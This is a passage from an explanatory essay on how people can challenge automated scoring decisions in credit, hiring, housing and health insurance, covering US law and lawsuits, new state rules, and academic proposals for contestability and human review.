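Only the first objection has a dedicated procedure. A dispute under the FCRA concerns whether the information in her file is accurate and complete, so she cannot use it to ask why debt counts double or whether somebody typed 3 instead of 2. Her dispute may fail even if the data are wrong. If the bank that made the car loan insists that she still owes it, the bureau may keep the entry. She can then sue or add a short statement to her file, but the statement would not change her score under the invented formula.

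### Can a lender say its model is too complex to explain?

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that writes Regulation B, stated in a circular that a lender could not use a model so complex that the lender was unable to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In a second circular, in September 2023, the bureau added that lenders could not just tick the closest reason on its sample form, which lists common ones, if the real reason was something else. For example, a lender that reduced a customer's credit limit because of her spending would generally have to identify the behaviour it objected to, because "purchasing history" was too vague.

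In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects, and in July 2026 it removed disparate impact from its credit rules, so neither circular is a reliable guide to what it would enforce today.

Most of the 2022 position holds without a circular, though, because the statute requires specific reasons, Regulation B requires the principal ones, and neither makes an exception for complex models. An applicant can also sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act without waiting for the bureau to act. The 2023 position is easier to challenge because the regulation doesn't specify how detailed a reason must be, and a judge might accept "purchasing history". Neither circular settled what a lender should do when LIME and SHAP rank the reasons differently.

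### The applicants suing Workday

American employers generally don't have to tell candidates why they were rejected. Discrimination law still applies, but a candidate has to find out for herself that software scored her and that it treated people like her worse than others.

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its tools screened him out of jobs at other companies because of his race, age and disability. Workday answered that employers make the decisions. Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", since they had plausibly delegated the work of rejecting and advancing people to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). This theory helps applicants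 because they can sue one vendor instead of hundreds of employers.

In May 2025, Lin let applicants aged 40 or over join a nationwide age claim, for which Mobley had to meet only a low standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026, she also allowed claims under California law and let a claim proceed that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment history, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

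Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that, in two filings on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and not to let the other claims proceed as class actions. The age group is limited to people who were "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features, and Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the great majority of those who joined. That may be true, but an applicant who receives a standard rejection can hardly supply such evidence, because Workday and its customers hold the records.

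Workday also notes that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, since most job applications end in rejection or silence. Comparing how often older and younger applicants advanced would be more useful. But Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include anyone's age, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse the data.

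Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She has not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate. Workday also challenged the age claim in January 2026, arguing that the federal age discrimination law protects only employees, not applicants, from practices that have a worse effect on older people. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have taken that view. If that view prevailed, older applicants would have to prove that someone meant to exclude them.

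Crude discrimination is much easier for an applicant to detect. Stewart cites a case that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, settled with the tutoring company iTutorGroup for $365,000 in 2023. The company's software had automatically rejected older applicants. According to the EEOC's complaint, one woman got an interview after she reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details. Such a test can reveal a fixed age limit, but a single pair of applications would reveal little about a tool that weighs hundreds of inputs.

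### Is an applicant's score a consumer report?

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which scores job applicants for large employers, in a California court in January 2026. The case later moved to federal court. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* argues that Eightfold's hidden scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, are consumer reports like those of a credit bureau. They do not have to prove discrimination to make this claim.

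If they are right, employers would have to do more than lenders do. Before rejecting someone because of a consumer report, an employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights, then wait a reasonable time before sending the final notice, as Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm for employers, explains. The applicant would see the report while she could still change the result.

In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency because its software only analyses information that applicants provide, for the employer's internal use (summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). However, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold also collects data from social media and other online sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

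Eightfold's argument is fairly strong for a tool that reads only the résumé, since an employer that sorts applications with a spreadsheet has not bought a report on anyone. It is much weaker for a tool that adds facts the applicant never supplied and cannot check. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supported the plaintiffs' reading in 2024 but withdrew that guidance in May 2025, so the court will have to interpret the statute without it.

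Even after a complete victory, applicants would face the same limits as consumers who dispute a credit report. An applicant could have Eightfold correct a wrong job title, but she could not use the dispute procedure to argue that a score of 2 out of 5 does not predict how well she would do the job.

### A tenant with a voucher

Mary Louis applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would pay much of her rent, and good references from her landlord. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the flat's landlord decline her. When she tried to appeal, the management company said it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

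In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, the plaintiffs argued that SafeRent's score relied on credit history and debts but ignored housing vouchers, and that this especially hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. They were challenging the score's construct validity, because a person's old debts are poor evidence of whether rent covered by a public agency will be paid.

SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not score applicants who use vouchers unless an independent body has validated the score for them. This remedy applies to the scoring formula itself, which a dispute under the FCRA could not challenge. But the settlement sets no precedent and does nothing for tenants without vouchers.

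### New state rules from January 2027

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It applies from January 1, 2027, the same day as California's new rules on automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two.

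| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses with revenue above about $28 million, data on 100,000 people or households, or most of their revenue from selling or sharing data |
| Role of the software | Its output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor | It decides without real human involvement |
| Notice beforehand | That the organisation uses such software | Also how the software works and how to opt out |
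| Information afterwards | A plain description of the decision and the software's part in it | On request, how the software used the person's data, what it produced and how that affected the result |
| Wrong data | A right to correct facts, but not scores or predictions | A general right to correct data, outside these rules |
| Human review | In some cases | A right to opt out or to appeal to a person, with exceptions |

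Colorado's test covers many more decisions than California's. If a loan officer considers a score along with other evidence, the score affects the result, so Colorado's rules apply. California's rules do not apply if the officer understands the score, reviews the other information and has the authority to decide differently. California's test is close to the European test for human involvement, and it gives businesses there a similar reason to put a person in the process.

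Colorado's correction right, like a dispute under the FCRA, covers the data used to produce a score but not the score itself. An applicant could correct her debt from 45 to 28 percent. If the software then returned 456 because of the mistyped weight, she could not demand a correction of the score, although it would be plainly wrong. She would need the human review, and the reviewer would need the announced rule to check the score.

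California's appeal is stronger because the reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision. But a company does not have to offer an appeal or an opt-out if it uses the software only to assess a candidate's ability for a job or a place at a school, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A rejected candidate may want to dispute that the software works, but the company holds the evidence about its validity. The rules may also help few borrowers because, although they cover lending decisions, California's privacy act exempts much of the data that banks already handle under a federal financial privacy law.

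### Too much regulation or too little?

Businesses object mainly to Colorado's timetable. In October 2026 the state's attorney general published draft rules that kept the January date, and promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) replies in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that this promise is not binding. The Chamber wants at least twelve months after the final rules appear, or a grace period or staged deadlines. It also complains that the state has not estimated what compliance will cost, and that parts of the draft go beyond the statute.

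The complaint about timing is reasonable where the duties depend on details the state has not yet settled. It is less persuasive for the basic duties of giving notice and correcting data, which companies have been able to read in the statute since May. Banks and technology companies also fear conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. A lender that already sends two federal notices can fairly ask for one letter that satisfies all three laws.

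Consumer advocates think the new law is too weak. EPIC, a privacy group, criticises its exemptions for many of the industries most likely to use such software. It also objects that individuals cannot sue, since only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The second objection matters more to a person with a refusal letter. If a company ignores her request for a review, she can complain to the attorney general, who does not have to act.

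### Could Washington override the states?

Federal attempts to block state AI laws have failed or remain unfinished. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to block one.

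In April 2026, xAI sued over Colorado's original law. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the suit could delay the replacement. Mills reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that enforcement was already suspended. But the attorney general kept writing rules for January, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan still treated January 1 as the deadline.

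The most comprehensive federal AI bill was still a discussion draft in the autumn of 2026. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, it would override some state laws but let states keep their authority over AI in employment. State rules on hiring software would therefore be protected. The exception does not cover lending or housing, so borrowers and tenants could still lose their new state rights, though they would keep the federal rights to notice and dispute that they have had since the 1970s.

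## What would a workable procedure for challenging a score contain?

American law lets a borrower who was refused credit correct her record, but she then has to apply again, and nobody has to check whether the same error led to other refusals. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a fuller right, modelled on due process, to challenge decisions made with AI. American proposals at the time relied mainly on audits and impact assessments, which examine a system as a whole. Kaminski and Urban want individuals to have a right to challenge decisions as well.

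An audit of the hypothetical lender would not reveal that one applicant had paid off her car loan. General regulation also depends on an official choosing to act, whereas a person with a right to challenge her score can start the process herself.

### Four ways to write the right

Kaminski and Urban classify procedures by how much the law settles in advance. As Hirsbrunner and colleagues explain, a "contestation rule" specifies details such as the notice people receive and the deadlines for complaints and replies, while a "contestation standard" states only that people may contest a decision and leaves the details for later. Kaminski and Urban also distinguish laws that supply grounds for a challenge from those that supply only a process.

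Kaminski and Urban study four existing laws, which fit these definitions roughly as follows.

| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Details fixed in advance | American copyright law: a user can object when a platform removes her video, and the platform must usually restore it within 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues | Fair Credit Billing Act: a cardholder has 60 days to dispute certain kinds of billing error, and the card issuer cannot collect the disputed amount while it investigates |
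| Details left open | Article 22 of the GDPR: a person may contest a decision by software alone, but the article does not describe the review or say what she must prove | The European "right to be forgotten": a person can ask a search engine to remove outdated results about her, but the search engine largely designs its own review |

The cardholder is in the best position to bring a challenge because she knows what counts as an error, and the card issuer has a reason to hurry because it cannot collect the disputed money in the meantime. But legislators can list billing errors more easily than scoring errors. A sensible law on scores would have fixed rules for wrong data and misapplied formulas, and a more open standard for disputes about construct validity, which is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure.

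### Planning for disputes before launch

*Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) defines contestability as "openness and responsivity to dispute" and studies how designers can build it into public systems. One of its cases is Amsterdam's parking enforcement, in which cars with cameras read number plates and software checks whether each driver has paid or has a permit. The city recognised only after launch that some unpaid stops, such as unloading at the kerb, deserved an exemption. It then had inspectors examine four photographs before anyone received a fine, and added a website where drivers could see the pictures and object.

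Another of his cases shows why information alone may disappoint people. Some of Amsterdam's charging stations vary their charging speed with the supply of solar power, and designers built a display to show drivers why their cars were charging slowly. The display did not meet drivers' needs, partly because they could not change what the station did.

Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies first ask whether to automate a decision at all, and that they plan an "off-ramp", a way to stop using the software if people cannot contest its results. Before launch, the agency should test the appeals process on real cases with the people it will affect and their lawyers. Its contract should prevent the supplier from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. If the agency waits until the first lawsuit to address this, it may have no right to see the formula it bought.

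### Notice, reasons and evidence

The procedure starts with notice. Landau and colleagues want agencies to tell the public before they adopt a system, so that people can object before it harms anyone. Each person should then learn that software played a part in her case and what she must present to contest it. Without notice, people don't know there is anything to appeal. The Rotterdam residents, for example, could not tell whether the fraud model had flagged them.

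The reasons for a refusal tell an applicant which evidence to look for. If a lender refuses her because of a car loan but doesn't say so, she may send payslips to prove her income when she needs a letter from the bank that made the loan.

She also needs access to the lender's evidence, including the data it used and the record of the calculation. Otherwise she can only assert that the reasons are wrong. The reviewer must also accept evidence that the software doesn't use, because a reviewer who looks only at what the software used will usually reach the same answer. Landau and colleagues give the example of a health programme that covers treatment when it is a "medical necessity". The software may check a fixed list of factors, but a patient should be able to prove necessity in other ways.

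### Letting people rerun the software

Stewart proposes a way for people to produce evidence without suing. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, a person could ask to test the system. She would enter up to 50 altered versions of her data and see how her score changed. The organisation would have to use the same version of the model that it used in her case. If it had not kept that version, the reviewer would presume in her favour.

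Letting applicants rerun their scores with different inputs could help where a letter of reasons does not. Suppose the lender has corrected an applicant's debt to 28 percent, but the software still contains a mistyped weight, so she scores 456. She enters 27 percent and gets 459. If the lender has announced that each percentage point of debt lowers the score by two points, she now has proof that the software subtracts three.

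For more complex systems, Stewart would let a person appeal if a change that should be irrelevant has a large effect, such as reversing the decision or moving her more than 15 percentile points in the ranking. The organisation would then have to justify the difference.

Deciding what should be irrelevant to a score is difficult, as Stewart's own example shows. Maria, a hypothetical 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. She scores 0.71 when she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, which is a good reason to suspect age discrimination. But she also scores 0.69 when she replaces two older technologies on her résumé with newer ones, and an employer may have good reason to prefer an engineer who knows the newer ones. Stewart accepts that a reviewer would have to settle such disputes, and proposes that regulators publish standard sets of changes to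 test.

The proposal also threatens secrecy more than he suggests. He argues that 50 queries reveal less than 1 percent of the possible cases in a system with 10 to 50 inputs, which is reassuring if the inputs interact in complicated ways. But a linear formula with 20 inputs has only 21 unknown numbers, so 21 well-chosen queries would reveal all of it, and the applicant could recover the invented formula with three queries.

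A lender could keep a simple formula secret by returning only "approve" or "refuse", but then the applicant could not see that a point of debt lowered the score by three points instead of two. Applicants have the most to gain from exact scores when the formula is simple, so a lender that wants to keep such a formula secret should have to justify the secrecy to a reviewer.

Some applicants would also use the tests to game the score. Stewart thinks this is a small risk in lending and hiring because applicants there want fair treatment for their real qualifications. He points out that civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of testers to landlords without causing widespread gaming. But those testers were looking for discrimination, whereas a borrower could use the tests to calculate how much debt to move to a relative. For fraud detection, where gaming is a greater danger, Stewart would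 allow only licensed representatives or regulators to run the tests.

Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one. To counter this, Stewart proposes unannounced testing by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently.

### A reviewer who can disagree

A reviewer needs the power to change the result, which Idaho's hearing officers lacked. She also needs time. An officer who must clear 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is enough to reread the score but not to check a loan with a bank. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for a "credible second look" and proposes that companies set up appeal units separate from the staff who made the decision, with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above those units.

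Even a reviewer with time and power may defer to the computer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

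Reviewers can also override good advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could override a bail algorithm. They estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent improved on it in accuracy and fairness.

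More encouraging evidence comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave staff some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff had other information about each family, so they did not depend on the score alone.

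All three studies concern first decisions, and an appeal should be easier in one respect because the person can point out what is wrong. The studies still suggest that a reviewer should see the applicant's evidence before the score. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, even when it was right, and the extra step did not lengthen their work. This order therefore makes a reviewer more independent but not necessarily more accurate. An organisation should also measure how often each reviewer's changes prove correct, since the bail study found large differences between judges.

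### What counts as winning

A workable procedure states what an applicant must prove. Otherwise, two people with the same evidence can get different answers. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. They consider a decision contestable if a person can show a serious possibility of error.

The lower standard makes sense at the start because the applicant has seen little of the evidence. A bank letter showing that she repaid the car loan should be enough to oblige the lender to investigate. The lender should then have to show that the refusal was correct, and if it cannot, she should win.

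Winning must also lead to a remedy. For the applicant, that means a new decision on her original application, at the interest rate available when she applied, not just a corrected file. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examines public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics principles, one of which argues that accountability must fall on those with the power to fix the problem or pay compensation. If the credit bureau supplied the wrong debt figure, the lender's promise to be more careful would not stop the bureau from sending the same figure to the next lender.

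Finally, the organisation should correct every case with the same fault, as it should after an audit. If it corrects only the applicant's case, the software will keep refusing loans to people who did not complain. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and type of challenges. A low rate is much harder to interpret than a high one, which they say may mean that an agency should redesign or abandon its system.

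### Millions of denials that nobody appeals

A low appeal rate can be misleading, as Medicare Advantage shows. In this American programme, private insurers provide health coverage mainly to people over 65, and they often require a doctor to get approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of the denials, but 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

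These figures imply about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded, and about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. Doctors probably appeal their strongest cases, and some win because they send paperwork that was missing the first time, so we cannot assume that 80 percent of the other denials were wrong. But if even one in ten was wrong, insurers wrongly denied about 360,000 of those requests, nearly as many as the appeals overturned.

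KFF also reports that the appeal rate has risen from 7.5 percent in 2019. For 2025, insurers reported that 67 percent of appealed denials were overturned in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the federal insurance marketplace (MedCity News, 2026). The 2025 figures come from a different kind of report, so they do not show that the success rate in Medicare Advantage fell.

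None of these figures separates denials that involved software from those that did not. Emma Ziegler argues in the Columbia Law Review (2026) that insurers' use of AI has made decisions about medical necessity less accurate and more opaque, and calls for more disclosure by insurers and easier access to appeals for patients.

A regulator can also find possible errors without waiting for appeals. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) reports that federal inspectors found denial rates for skilled nursing care requests ranging from 0.4 to 23 percent across 19 Medicare Advantage organisations. Differences between their patients may explain part of that range, but a regulator could reasonably start by checking a sample of denials from the insurers with the highest rates.

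### Would a human decision be easier to contest?

A loan officer who refuses an applicant after an interview may not know why he distrusted her, but he can always give a respectable reason. Defenders of automated decisions can fairly ask why software should face stricter demands than the officer. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people should have a right to a human decision maker and prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

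The bail study supports his doubts about the value of human judgment. But a person can need an appeal even when scores are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 20 percent of the people with a predicted default risk of 20 percent do default. A lender's scores could be well calibrated even if one applicant's score was wrong because it counted a loan she had already repaid. She needs someone to correct the error, and the same software could then make the new decision.

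People and software also need different kinds of questioning because, as Stewart points out, a lawyer can cross-examine an official but not a program. When an official makes the final decision after seeing a score, a challenger may need both to cross-examine the official and to run tests on the program. Huang and Grote note that the challenger must also understand how the official used the recommendation. If the official's reasons are hidden, that is a reason to improve appeals against officials, not to weaken appeals against software.

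### People without time or money

Appeals favour people with the money and time to pursue them. Landau and colleagues observe that low-income people struggle with confusing forms, cannot pay lawyers, and may have to miss work or leave children with someone else. Levesque (2024) describes a related inequality, "analog privilege", in which elites get human attention while everyone else gets automated treatment. A procedure that offers human review only to those who persist could make this inequality worse.

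Plain forms, free advice and the option of having someone else bring the challenge would all help. Many of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues examined favoured letting lawyers, government bodies and other groups act for the person affected. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) finds that unions and professional associations already challenge AI systems, often before anyone has suffered immediate harm. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, would go further by recognising group rights to contest.

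A group challenge suits errors that affect many people. If 500 applicants were refused loans because of one mistyped weight, a consumer organisation could prove the mistake once and ask for a remedy for all of them. But a group challenge would not discover the error with the paid-off car loan, which affects only one person.

Automatic review can reach people who never complain. Suppose the lender picks 200 refusals at random each month and a reviewer contacts those applicants to check their data, because a false debt figure looks normal in the file. If a fault caused 2 percent of all refusals, each sample would have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them. The lender could also review every refusal close to the cut-off, where a small error is most likely to have changed the result.

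### A flood of appeals written by AI

Language models can write an appeal in seconds, so the number of appeals could rise sharply. Landau and colleagues mention a similar danger, that AI bots could flood agencies with comments on proposed rules, and call for research on it. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) already warned that courts could not handle the appeals from automated decisions made on a large scale.

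If an appeal takes a reviewer half an hour, the 470,000 Medicare Advantage appeals in 2024 would have needed about 130 full-time reviewers. Appeals against all 4.1 million denials would have needed about 1,140, or 4,600 if each took two hours. The increase is large but manageable for an industry that handles 53 million requests a year. Many of the extra appeals might also succeed, since some would come from people with strong cases who had no help before.

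Organisations can make appeals quicker to review without restricting the right to appeal. A form that asks for the disputed fact and a supporting document is quicker to check than a ten-page letter. Reviewers can group appeals that allege the same fault and investigate it once. If an organisation uses another language model to reject weak appeals, a person should check at least a sample of the rejections, because models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.
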